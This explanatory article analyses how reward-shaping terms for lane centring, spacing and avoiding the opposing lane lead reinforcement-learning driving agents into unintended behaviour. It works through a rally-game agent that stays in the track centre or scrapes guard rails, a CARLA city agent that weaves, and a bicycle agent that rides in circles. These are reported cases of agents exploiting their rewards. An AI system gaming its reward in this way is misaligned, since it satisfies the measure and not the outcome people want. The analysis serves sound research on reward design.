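# Unintended driving behaviour from reward terms for lane centring, vehicle spacing and avoiding the opposing lane

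## How driving rewards work and what shaping terms add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers use this method to train driving agents, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no damage. They usually write the reward by hand, and many add terms for habits that tend to go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, away from other vehicles and out of the opposing lane. The agent then optimises for these habits along with everything else in the reward. In several documented cases, the agent learned to weave, stand still, drive slowly or stay behind an obstacle instead of passing it, none of which was wanted.

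### One short drive

Suppose a car has to travel 200 metres down a city street to a parking bay. Ten times a second the agent reads the situation (its speed, its position in the lane, the positions of other vehicles) and picks a steering angle and a pedal position. The rule by which it picks, usually a neural network, is its policy. Each tenth of a second is one time step and brings one reward r. The sum of the rewards over the drive is the return:

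G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, scales down each later reward. The agent effectively looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps per second. During training, the agent drives the street many times, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher returns.

Suppose the only reward is 100 on arrival. An untrained policy steers more or less at random, hits the kerb within seconds and receives 0. A slightly better policy gets a little further before hitting the kerb but also receives 0, so comparing the two drives gives the learning algorithm no information about how to improve. If the car does arrive by luck, the 100 is credited to about 200 decisions together, most of which may have been irrelevant or even bad. Discounting weakens the signal further. At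 γ = 0.99, an arrival reward of 100 counts for about 13.5 at the start of a 200-step drive, and for less than 0.005 at the start of a 1,000-step drive, which lasts under two minutes.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a critical review by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), describes driving as a task with delayed feedback because much of the value of a drive lies at its end. The review suggests this is one reason designers are so tempted to reward good-looking behaviour during the drive.

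### True reward, proxy reward and shaping term

A true reward measures only the outcomes people want from a drive. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. With a proxy reward, the designer instead rewards something that usually accompanies good driving. A shaping term is a part of the reward that encourages a way of driving to speed up learning.

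A reward term is often both a proxy and a shaping term, since "proxy" describes what the term measures and "shaping" describes why the designer added it. A penalty for distance from the middle of the lane is usually both. It is a proxy because staying centred is not the purpose of a trip, but a car that does so seldom hits the kerb. It is also a shaping term because it gives an untrained agent something to improve from the start of training.

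In typical form, with w as a positive weight that the designer chooses, the three terms look like this at each time step:

- Lane-centring term: −w·|y|/L, where y is the sideways distance from the middle of the lane and L is the lane's width.
- Spacing term: −w·max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest vehicle and D is the distance beyond which closeness no longer counts. A designer can also write it as a bonus, w·min(1, d/D). The bonus is larger than the penalty by exactly w at every step, which makes a difference as soon as the agent can influence how long the drive lasts.
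- Opposing-lane term: −w·o, where o is the share of the vehicle's footprint, between 0 and 1, that lies in the lane of oncoming traffic.

Knox and colleagues think shaping terms generally do not belong in a driving reward unless the designer can show that they are safe. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", which follows the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning. A measure that correlates with good driving under ordinary policies may stop doing so once an algorithm optimises it hard.

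True outcomes can conflict with each other too. A fuel cost, for example, discourages acceleration even where accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that trading one wanted outcome for another can leave people better off overall, and that a correctly weighted fuel cost would have almost no influence on collisions. A gain in a shaping term that worsens a wanted outcome is simply a loss. This seems right in principle, but it depends on correct weights, and there is no agreed set for driving. The boundary between true and shaping terms is also blurred in places. Keeping out of the opposing lane is partly a matter of law, and obeying the law is one of the wanted outcomes. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that sorting terms into the two groups is subjective.

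### Shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged

Shaping rewards caused unintended behaviour before they were used on cars. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back still gives −1, so the pair gives a net reward of +1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one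 that goes straight to the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because the pair then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. It starts from a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, a state being a full description of the situation at one moment. For a step from state s to state s′ the shaping term is

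F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take a drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With each later step discounted as usual, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last terms. If Φ is zero where the drive ends, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original reward.

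The condition on the final state needs care in driving because simulated drives can end in many ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator first published in 2017. The endings in those papers include arrival, collision, straying too far from the lane, standing still for too long and running out of time. Suppose Φ grows with progress from 0 at the start to 50 at the destination. A car that crashes halfway has received about 25 in shaping reward, while a car that never set off has received none, so shaping favours crashing halfway over staying put. If the designer sets Φ to zero at every ending, the crash adds a shaping term of −25, which cancels the shaping reward received earlier.

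Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal. A shaping term without the potential-based form may still be harmless on a particular road, but this is not guaranteed, and the designer has to argue that it is harmless from the roads and traffic at hand.

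The usual lane-centring term lacks this guarantee. Two drives can have the same start state, end state and number of steps even if the car stays centred in one and spends ten steps off-centre in the other to avoid a pothole. Any potential-based term adds the same total to both drives, because the total depends only on the start and end states and the number of steps. A fixed penalty of 1 per step off-centre adds 0 to the first drive and, without discounting, −10 to the second, which no choice of Φ can produce. The same comparison shows that the spacing and opposing-lane terms given above are not potential-based either.

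A potential-based version would set Φ = −|y|, with y in metres. At γ = 0.9, a car receives −0.9 for moving one metre off-centre, +0.1 for staying there another step, and +1 for returning to the centre. Discounted to the moment of departure, these rewards are −0.9, 0.09 and 0.81, so the later two cancel the initial penalty for drifting. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for tracking tasks in general: direct shaping rewards the current level of Φ at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards improvement in Φ.

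Potential-based shaping rewards cancel out over a drive, so they can't make keeping to the middle of the lane valuable for its own sake. A designer who wants that has to put it into the true reward, with a weight they are prepared to defend. Potential-based shaping is better suited to giving hints. Klassen notes that the most helpful potential is the best return still achievable from each state, so an estimate of the remaining distance or time is a natural candidate for a drive.

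### Changed optimum and local optimum

A shaping term can lead to unwanted driving by two routes, and small examples show the difference. Both leave out discounting.

In the first example, a delivery van blocks part of the lane. The true reward is 10 for arrival minus 0.1 per second. A car arrives after 20 seconds if it steers around the van and after 80 if it waits for the van to leave. The designer then adds a lane-centring penalty of 1 per metre off-centre per second. Passing the van means driving 1.5 metres off-centre for six seconds.

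| Policy | True return | Lane-centring penalty | Return used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around the van | 8 | −9 | −1 |
| Wait behind the van | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The shaping term has changed the optimum, so an undesired policy now has the highest return. A better learning algorithm or a longer training run will only make the car wait more reliably. If the weight were below two thirds of the chosen value, passing would still have the higher return, and on a street without vans the penalty might never cause a problem. A potential-based term would have kept the comparison at 8 for passing against 2 for waiting.

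As an example of the second route, consider a car behind a slow lorry on a road with two lanes in the same direction, their centres 3.5 metres apart. Following the lorry gives a return of 10 over the drive, and overtaking gives 16. The lane-centring term subtracts 3 for every metre between the car and the centre of the nearest lane. If the car follows the lorry from half a metre to the side, the return falls to 8.5, and at one metre it falls to 7. Only a complete lane change gives the 16, minus a small penalty for the crossing. Overtaking is still the best policy under this reward, but an algorithm that tries small variations on following finds each of them worse and may keep following the lorry. Following is a local optimum, which means that small changes do not improve it although a better policy exists under the same reward.

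Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, write that a reward for staying near the centreline helps a vehicle learn quickly to keep to the track. They also warn that combining it with safety rewards may leave the vehicle persistently following others at low speed. They present this as a lesson from design practice and report no experiment for it. They still consider shaping effective enough to keep using until something better comes along, provided that designers examine the side effects.

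An agent can get stuck in a local optimum even without a shaping term. Suppose the reward is 20 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. An agent that crashes on 60 per cent of its drives early in training averages −52, so the quickest way for it to improve is to stop driving. Driving scores higher than parking once the crash rate falls below one in six, and a policy that crashes once in a hundred drives would average 18.8, but an agent that has stopped driving gets no practice. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem as an argument against realistic collision penalties. They reply that a good enough starting policy, or a penalty that starts small and grows during training, can get the agent past it.

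More exploration or a better starting point may free an agent from a local optimum, but neither helps if the shaping terms have changed the optimum itself. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimum unchanged, though a particular algorithm can still get stuck before reaching it. One of the diagnostic checks that Knox and colleagues propose helps to tell the two problems apart by comparing the returns of the observed and desired behaviour under the reward actually used.

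### How common the terms are

Among the CARLA papers reviewed by Delavari and colleagues, the most common reward terms include collision penalties (72 papers), penalties for deviating from the lane centre or planned path (38 papers), and speed control. Spacing terms are less common. Three papers reward distance from close obstacles, and a handful of others reward a safe gap or time interval to the vehicle in front. The review names only one paper with an explicit opposing-lane penalty. That count probably understates how often designers discourage driving on the wrong side, since five papers penalise crossing lane markings, and on an ordinary two-way street one of those markings separates the two directions of traffic.

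Lane-centring terms are still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent in the MetaDrive simulator on a reward with four parts: progress along the centreline, speed, a large reward or penalty at the end of the drive, and a penalty for sideways offset. The offset term is −|y|/L, with a weight of 1.0. The speed term has a weight of 0.1 and reaches that value at 80 km/h, so an offset of a tenth of the lane's width cancels the entire speed bonus, though not the separate reward for progress. The full offset penalty applies at every step, so it is not potential-based.

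The best counts of reward shaping of all kinds come from Knox and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version 2023). They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping and considered two more arguable. Their examples include terms for lane centring, vehicle spacing and avoiding the opposing lane. The sample is small and several years old, but it comes from well-regarded venues, where one would expect the most carefully designed rewards.

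They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and eight of those ten were among the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from its true reward or argued that its shaping was safe. Only three reported the return their policies achieved. The others used other performance measures, which makes it hard to tell whether unwanted behaviour came from the reward or from incomplete learning. Only one of the ten papers stated its reward, discount factor, time step and termination conditions in full, so outsiders often lack the information they need to recalculate a published reward.

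Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by trial and error, tuning weights or swapping terms until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that such tuning catches the crudest failures before publication. It may also fit the reward to the roads and training times the team tried. Of the eight papers with shaping (not quite the same eight), two acknowledged it, and only one of those, by Jaritz and colleagues (2018) on a car in a racing video game, discussed how the shaping had affected the driving.

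## A rally car that would not leave the middle of the track

Rally drivers compete on time, and the fastest way round a bend usually cuts close to its inside edge. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent trained in the video game World Rally Championship 6. It coped with snow, slopes and even some hairpin bends, but kept to the middle of the road throughout. The researchers had added a lane-centring term to the reward to stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. They also trained an agent without the term and published the results of both.

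### The agent and its training

The agent received the car's speed and an 84-by-84-pixel image from a forward-facing camera. At each step it chose one of 32 combinations of steering, accelerator, brake and handbrake. More than half included the accelerator, to encourage speed, and the handbrake was there so that the car could learn to drift round hairpins.

The learning algorithm was A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Several copies of the agent drive at the same time in separate copies of the game, and all of them train one shared network. One part of the network, the actor, is the policy. Another part, the critic, estimates the return still to come from the current situation. After at most five steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate of the return still to come, and compares the total with the critic's earlier estimate. Actions that turned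 out better than estimated become more likely.

Nine copies of the game ran on three tracks with a total length of 29.6 km. Each car started from a random checkpoint and restarted from another whenever it stopped making progress, left the road or went the wrong way. After 140 million steps, the cars averaged 73 km/h and hit something, such as a guard rail or an obstacle, 5.4 times per kilometre. Jaritz and colleagues found that even the best human players hit things in this game. The reward contained no penalty for hits, but they became rarer during training because each one slowed the car down.

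### From the guard rail to the middle of the road

The game's own score arrives only at the end of a track, so the researchers calculated a reward for every frame. They started from one that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had used in a simpler racing game:

R = v cos α

Here v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the direction of the road. A car that drives fast along the road earns a lot, and one that drives across it earns little. But a guard rail runs in the same direction as the road, so a car scraping along it has an α of about zero and loses nothing except the speed that the friction costs. The agent trained on this reward did slide along the rail. Jaritz and colleagues responded by subtracting the distance d from the middle of the road:

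R = v(cos α − d)

To compare the two rewards, Jaritz and colleagues trained the smaller network from Mnih's work on a single track. With the centring term, the car had 2.3 hits per kilometre, against 9.2 without it, and averaged 91.4 km/h, against 106.3 km/h. The term reduced hits by three quarters and average speed by 14 per cent. The researchers describe the faster agent's driving style as much rougher.

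The loss of speed is less certain than the drop in hits. *End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Perot, Jaritz and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary study with the same two rewards, found that the centred car was faster, at 88.0 km/h against 82.9, and crashed less, at 0.9 times per kilometre against 6.2. The paper attributes the speed difference to the other car sliding along the rail, which slowed it down. In the study a year later, the car without the centring term hit things even more often than its 2017 counterpart, yet it was faster than the centred car. The later agent had a handbrake, which the earlier one lacked, and neither paper reports repeated training runs, so it's hard to say which speed result is more typical. The centring term made the car much safer in both studies.

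Jaritz and colleagues write that the car did not follow the best racing trajectories, such as taking turns on the inside, because the network lacks anticipation and the car always tries to stay in the centre of the track.

### What a racing line would have earned

The second reason can be checked with the formula. The arithmetic below is not in the paper. Suppose the car's heading stays close to that of the road, so that cos α is about 1. In the middle of the road the reward per step is then simply v. A racing line that is 10 per cent faster, with a mean offset of d, earns 1.1v(1 − d). That is more than v only if

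d < 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09.

A driving line with a mean offset of 0.5 would have to be twice as fast as a centred one to earn the same reward. The agent trained without the centring term was only 16 per cent faster than the one trained with it, which would make up for a mean offset of no more than 0.14.

Jaritz and colleagues do not clearly state the unit of d, so it is unclear how far 0.09 is on the road. If d is in metres, the limit is nine centimetres, and a car more than a metre from the middle would receive a negative reward for any forward movement. That seems harsh on a rally road, so they may have rescaled the distance. If d is instead a fraction of half the road's width, the limit is 27 centimetres on a road six metres wide. A racing line that swings from one edge of the road to the other far exceeds both limits.

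Over a whole track, the racing line compares even worse, because speed doesn't raise the undiscounted return of a completed drive, while every metre driven off-centre lowers it. A faster car earns more per step but needs fewer steps to finish, and the two effects cancel exactly. On a 10 km track with 30 steps per second, a perfectly centred car at 50 km/h needs 21,600 steps and earns 50 in each. At 100 km/h it needs 10,800 steps and earns 100 in each. Both total 1,080,000. Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a centred drive over 9.87 km at 73 km/h, and speed cancels out of their sum in the same way.

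The agent learned to drive fast because of discounting. Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers that the discount factor was 0.99 and each step lasted 33 milliseconds, which gave the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps, or 3.3 seconds. A faster car covers more road in that time, about 67 metres at 73 km/h. The limit of 0.09 still holds for steady driving, since discounting scales both sides of the comparison equally.

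In a bend, though, the timing of the rewards also discourages the racing line. The car loses reward as soon as it moves away from the middle before the bend, but part of the benefit comes later, as a higher speed on the following straight. A reward 3.3 seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one ten seconds away for about 5 per cent.

The car seems to stay in the middle because the reward term changed the optimal policy, which a potential-based term would not have done. Small deviations from the middle may still increase the total reward where they allow much more speed, but the best policy under this reward stays close to the centre line.

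### Two penalties that leave the road free

Jaritz and colleagues also tried two rewards that take the road's width w into account. The first has a margin without any penalty:

R = v(cos α − max(d − 0.5w, 0))

As long as the car is on the road, d is at most half the width and the penalty is zero. Beyond the edge it grows with distance. The second replaces the sharp corner at the edge with a smooth S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

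R = v(cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(d − 0.5w))))

The three penalties below are for a road six metres wide, with d in metres. Each is a fraction of the speed reward, so a penalty of 1 cancels that reward.

| Distance from the middle | Original centring penalty | With margin | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 m | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 m | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 m (edge of the road) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
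| 4 m | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |

Under either variant, a racing line that is 10 per cent faster would earn more reward than the middle of the track at almost any position on the road. With the sigmoid, the two earn equal reward when the car is about 0.6 metres from the edge, rather than nine centimetres from the middle.

In the same test on a single track, all three rewards that used d led to far fewer hits and faster learning than v cos α. The margin variant did worst of the three. Jaritz and colleagues suggest that a partly constant function is probably less suited to optimisation by gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments. This is plausible, because the margin variant gives the same reward for position anywhere on the road, so the algorithm can't learn from differences in position until the car leaves the road.

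There may also be a simpler reason. If d is measured from the middle of the car, a car 1.8 metres wide that scrapes along a rail at the road's edge is still 0.9 metres inside the limit. The margin variant then doesn't penalise it, and neither does the reward that variant was meant to improve on. But the sigmoid's penalty is also small, at less than 3 per cent, so this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two variants, and some of that difference could be chance.

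The sigmoid result is more useful to a designer because it suggests that most of the reduction in hits did not require a penalty in the middle of the road. Jaritz and colleagues compared the variants by their hits and did not report whether either of these agents took bends on the inside.

### The reward or the network

That missing comparison would have helped to separate the two reasons they gave for the car staying near the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues quote only the reason about the track centre. They note that the reward explicitly encourages this behaviour, and use it as their example of a learned loophole in driving research. The arithmetic supports them, and the reward is enough to explain the behaviour, because even a network with perfect anticipation would have stayed near the middle if it maximised this reward.

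The other reason could still hold. A racing line requires the car to position itself for a bend before reaching it, so an agent that cannot do this would miss the line under any reward. Jaritz and colleagues designed their own, slightly deeper network to handle distant parts of the image better and expected a significant effect on the racing style, but it drove much like the smaller one. On all three tracks it covered 14 per cent more distance per run and had 13 per cent fewer hits per kilometre, but needed longer training. Both networks were trained on a reward that favours the middle, which could have hidden any improvement in anticipation, so their similar driving does not rule out vision as the bottleneck. The short horizon set by the discount factor is a further limit, which comes from the training set-up rather than the network.

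In a later experiment, reported in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) varied the reward while keeping the network fixed. A conventional controller steered a simulated one-tenth-scale car along a precalculated racing line, and a neural network could correct the steering. One of the rewards increased with speed along a reference line and decreased with distance from it. The car took 9.5 seconds per lap when the reference was the middle of the track and 8.5 seconds when it was the line of least curvature. Since only the reference line had changed, this is fairly direct evidence that a centring term can slow a racing agent.

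When they rewarded only progress, however, the centre line gave the better lap time (8.5 seconds against 9.6), so differences of a second may not always reflect the line that the reward favours. All their networks kept away from the edges of the track, whatever the reward, and none matched the conventional controller, which took 7.2 seconds on its own, so something other than centring was evidently slowing these agents too.

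The safety benefit appeared again when the researchers placed random obstacles on the track. The car trained to stay near the centre completed 99.9 per cent of its laps, at an average of 9.4 seconds, while the one trained on the faster line completed 94.3 per cent, at 8.8 seconds. A designer's choice between them should depend on the purpose of the drive. In a race, lap time matters most and a centring term lengthens it, but on an ordinary road most people would accept a slightly slower drive to reduce the risk of a crash.

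### Rewarding time and progress

Other racing agents have shown the same preference for the middle. *Learn 2 Rage* (2024), which describes an entry to a simulated racing competition, reports that its agent "heavily favoured the track centre" and oscillated to either side of it. The developers added a penalty for large steering changes and another for the time spent in each segment of the track. The time penalty addresses the problem that speed cancels out of the return, because a slow lap is now penalised more than a fast one even without discounting.

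*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) instead uses progress as its main reward, measured by projecting the car's position onto the nearest point of the centre line. The centre line is only a reference for measuring progress, so a car loses none by driving away from it. Separate penalties directly discourage cutting corners and using collisions with barriers to change direction quickly.

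Unlike v cos α, measuring progress in this way also favours the inside of a bend. On a quarter-circle with a radius of 50 metres at the centre line, a car three metres further in drives about 74 metres but makes 79 metres of progress. v cos α would reward it only for the 74 metres it drove, so the shorter path would bring no advantage of its own.

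## A city-driving agent that weaved around the lane centre

A lane-centring term does not guarantee straight driving, even in city traffic, where there is no racing line and people usually want a car to stay near the middle of the lane. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that drives through simulated towns with a single front camera. The agent won the camera-only track of the CARLA challenge, an open competition in the CARLA simulator. With an early version of the reward function, agents swung from side to side because weaving near the middle of the lane earned almost as much reward as driving straight.

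### Speed, position and heading

The agent had to keep to its lane, obey traffic lights, avoid vehicles and pedestrians, and follow turning instructions at intersections. The researchers began by training the first part of its network, the encoder, on about a million labelled images to recognise traffic lights, road markings and obstacles, and to estimate the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its angle to the road. They then froze the encoder and used reinforcement learning to train only the layers that choose an action.

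Moutarde (2024) says in the course slides *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the aim was a reward close to how a person would describe the driving task. The early reward had two components. One was highest when the car drove at a desired speed, which was normally 40 km/h but fell towards zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. The other was a lane-centring term, which was 0 in the middle of the lane and fell to −1 at the lane's edge, 2 metres from the middle. The drive ended with a reward of −1 if the car went past the edge, collided, ran a red light, or stood still for no reason.

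After seeing the agents weave, the researchers added a third component, a penalty for the angle between the car and the planned path. Knox and colleagues, who corresponded with them, give the full formula for each step:

r = r_speed + 0.5 · r_position + 0.5 · r_heading

The three parts are:

- r_speed = 1 − |v − v\*|/40, where v is the car's speed and v\* the desired speed, both in km/h.
- r_position = −d/2, where d is the distance from the planned path in metres.
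- r_heading = −min(1, |θ|/10), where θ is the angle to the path in degrees. In turns at intersections, the 10 becomes 25, so the same angle costs less.

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 per step when the car is at the desired speed, in the middle of the lane and parallel to it. Later CARLA agents have used the same type of reward, and one of them learned to stand still.

### What a weave costs

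The following arithmetic is not in either paper. Suppose the car follows a regular wave around the middle of the lane, swinging 0.2 metres to each side and completing a cycle every 20 metres. These dimensions are only an example, because Toromanoff and colleagues do not report how widely their early agents swung.

The car's mean distance from the middle is 2/π times the amplitude, or about 0.127 metres. The position term therefore costs

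0.5 × 0.127/2 ≈ 0.03 per step.

In each cycle the car moves 0.8 metres sideways in total: 0.2 metres out and 0.2 metres back on each side. Over 20 metres of road that is an average slope of 0.04, or an angle of about 2.3°. The heading term costs

0.5 × 2.3/10 ≈ 0.11 per step.

Without the heading term, the weaving car still receives about 97 per cent of the maximum reward. It loses as much reward as a car that drives perfectly straight but 1.3 km/h too slowly. With the heading term, it loses between four and five times as much for weaving.

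Neither paper reports whether the position term had a weight of 0.5 before the heading term existed. With a weight of 1, weaving would have reduced the reward by about 0.06 per step, still only as much as a 2.5 km/h speed error.

| Drive | Position penalty per step | Heading penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, in the middle | 0 | 0 |
| Straight, 13 cm to one side | 0.03 | 0 |
| Weave of 0.2 m every 40 m | 0.03 | 0.06 |
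| Weave of 0.2 m every 20 m | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Weave of 0.1 m every 10 m | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The position term gives nearly the same penalty to a car that weaves 20 centimetres to each side of the lane centre and one that drives straight 13 centimetres off-centre. The penalty also doesn't depend on how quickly the car swings back and forth, because only the width of the weave affects the average distance from the centre.

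At 40 km/h, each 20-metre weave takes 1.8 seconds and pushes passengers sideways with a peak acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², a quarter of gravity, which they would notice at once. No term in the early reward measured this acceleration. Knox and colleagues use passenger experience as their example of a missing attribute, an outcome that people care about but the reward leaves out. They point out that an agent rewarded only for progress may accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers dislike.

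The rally car's reward included its heading through the factor cos α, but that factor would have done little to discourage this weave. The cosine is almost flat around zero, so the weave would lower it by only 0.1 per cent on average. The penalty that Toromanoff and colleagues chose grows in proportion to the angle, so even small angles reduce the reward noticeably.

### A correct ranking with a small margin

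The agent seems to have kept weaving because driving a little straighter raised the return too little for the algorithm to learn from reliably. The early reward ranked straight driving above weaving, so the lane-centring term had not changed the optimum, as it had for the rally car. A local optimum doesn't explain the weave well either, because narrowing the weave slightly always raises the return slightly, so an algorithm that follows small improvements should end up driving straight.

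The agent's learning algorithm, a variant of deep Q-learning, estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It compares 108 actions, which combine 27 steering values with four pedal settings. Knox and colleagues give the time step as a tenth of a second and the discount factor as 0.99, so a perfect drive that continues indefinitely has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

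If the agent steers slightly wrong and the car points 1° away from the lane for one step at 40 km/h, the car moves about 2 centimetres sideways. The position term then reduces the reward by 0.005 per step. Even if the car takes two seconds to return, the total reduction is only about 0.1. To learn the better steering value, the network has to distinguish between returns that differ by roughly 0.1 and can be as high as 100. The heading term reduces the reward by 0.05 in the same step that the car points the wrong way, which is ten times the position term's reduction per step.

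This explanation is an inference, because the researchers do not report how accurate the network's estimates were, but it fits their remark about nearly equal rewards. It also suggests that better learning could have reduced the weaving, whereas for the rally car it would only have strengthened the preference for the middle of the track.

The early reward would pass the comparison of returns that Knox and colleagues recommend, since driving straight scores higher than weaving, but the agents still weaved. A reward term can fail because it scores good driving only slightly higher than bad, so a designer needs to check the size of the difference as well as its direction.

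### Training without the heading term

Toromanoff and colleagues trained an agent without the heading term to measure the term's effect, using the same frozen encoder as in their other reward and steering experiments. The encoder had learned to estimate the car's angle to the road, so this agent still had information about its heading but received no direct reward for using it.

The researchers tested each agent in Town05, a CARLA town with many multi-lane roads, on ten routes with ten intersections each. Each agent drove every route ten times in varying weather, among 50 other vehicles and with pedestrians stepping out ahead of it every 20 to 30 seconds. A test drive ended early only if the agent left the road, so that the researchers could keep counting other infractions. They measured oscillation as the mean absolute angle between the car and the road.

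| Agent | Heading term | Mean heading error | Intersections crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 steering values | yes | 0.84° | 75.8% |
| 9 steering values | yes | 0.88° | 74.4% |
| Heading term removed | no | 1.39° | 64.7% |
| Constant desired speed | yes | 1.51° | 50.3% |
| Network outputs changes in steering | yes | 1.64° | 64.5% |

With the heading term and 27 steering values, the agent's error was 40 per cent lower than without the term, and the share of intersections it crossed was 11 percentage points higher. If the whole error came from a regular weave every 20 metres, the swing to each side would have narrowed from about 12 to 7 centimetres. This estimate is rough because the measure also counts angles unrelated to weaving, such as those in a badly taken bend.

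The gain in intersections suggests that the heading term improved more than just comfort. A car's heading determines where it will be a moment later, so the term may have helped the agent correct its course before it drifted out of the lane. The term made little difference to braking. The agent with it passed 98.3 per cent of traffic lights without an infraction and 81.6 per cent of pedestrians without a collision, compared with 99 and 77.7 per cent for the agent without it.

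The speed component had a much larger effect. When the researchers kept the desired speed constant, the agent passed only 31 per cent of traffic lights correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance, and 42 per cent of pedestrians without a collision. With the adaptive speed, a car waiting at a red light receives a speed reward of 1 per step. With a constant desired speed of 40 km/h, it receives 0 for waiting and 1 for driving on, and the only deterrent is that running the light ends the drive. Shaping clearly helped this agent learn to brake, and here the speed rewards for waiting and driving on differed by as much as a full point per step.

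These comparisons use very few training runs. One run of 20 million steps, equivalent to 23 days of driving, took more than a week on a single graphics card. Toromanoff and colleagues repeated runs for only three experiments, all about the encoder, and judged the training to be "roughly stable". In one, two runs crossed 64.4 per cent of intersections on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. In another, five runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

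If the reward experiments also varied by 5.7 points, two runs with an identical set-up would differ by 11 points or more about one time in six. If they varied by 2.5 points, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The agents with 9 and 27 steering values differ only in how finely they steer and gave almost the same results, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers published no repeated measurements of heading error, so the size of the heading term's effect on weaving is uncertain.

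### Steering also caused oscillation

The ablation also shows that the reward was not the only cause. One agent's network output a change in steering, which was added to the previous steering angle. This agent had the highest heading error, even though its reward included the heading term. Toromanoff and colleagues call this result surprising but do not explain it. Such an agent may react more slowly because it has to choose an opposite change to straighten the wheels after a correction. If it does so a step or two late, the car has already swung past its intended line.

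The steering values mattered too, because the algorithm can only choose from a fixed list. In preliminary experiments with five values, the agents oscillated and failed to stay in their lane. If a bend needs an angle between two available values, the car can follow it only by switching between them, whatever the reward. Using nine values removed most of this problem, and using 27 brought no significant further improvement.

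A third remedy required no further training. The researchers saved copies of the network at different points in the same run, for example after 8, 9 and 10 million steps, and averaged the actions chosen by three consecutive copies. This reduced oscillations "by a large margin" and added less than 10 per cent to the computing time. Averaging allows steering values between those on the list and cancels some of the errors that differ between copies. That would fit the idea that the best steering values were nearly tied, so that small errors in the estimates determined which one the agent chose. All the published results come from averaged agents, including the 1.39° without the heading term, so a single copy probably weaved more.

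### The side effects of a heading penalty

The heading term is also a shaping term, and it can discourage useful movements. As long as the angle stays below 10°, the total heading penalty for a manoeuvre depends on how far the car moves sideways and how fast it drives, but hardly on how gradually it moves. By the published formula, moving one metre to the side and back at 40 km/h incurs a heading penalty of about 5 points before discounting, whether the car does so over 30 metres or 100. The position term adds a penalty for the time spent off-centre. Both penalties give an agent a reason to stay on the planned path even where a gentle detour around a pothole would be better.

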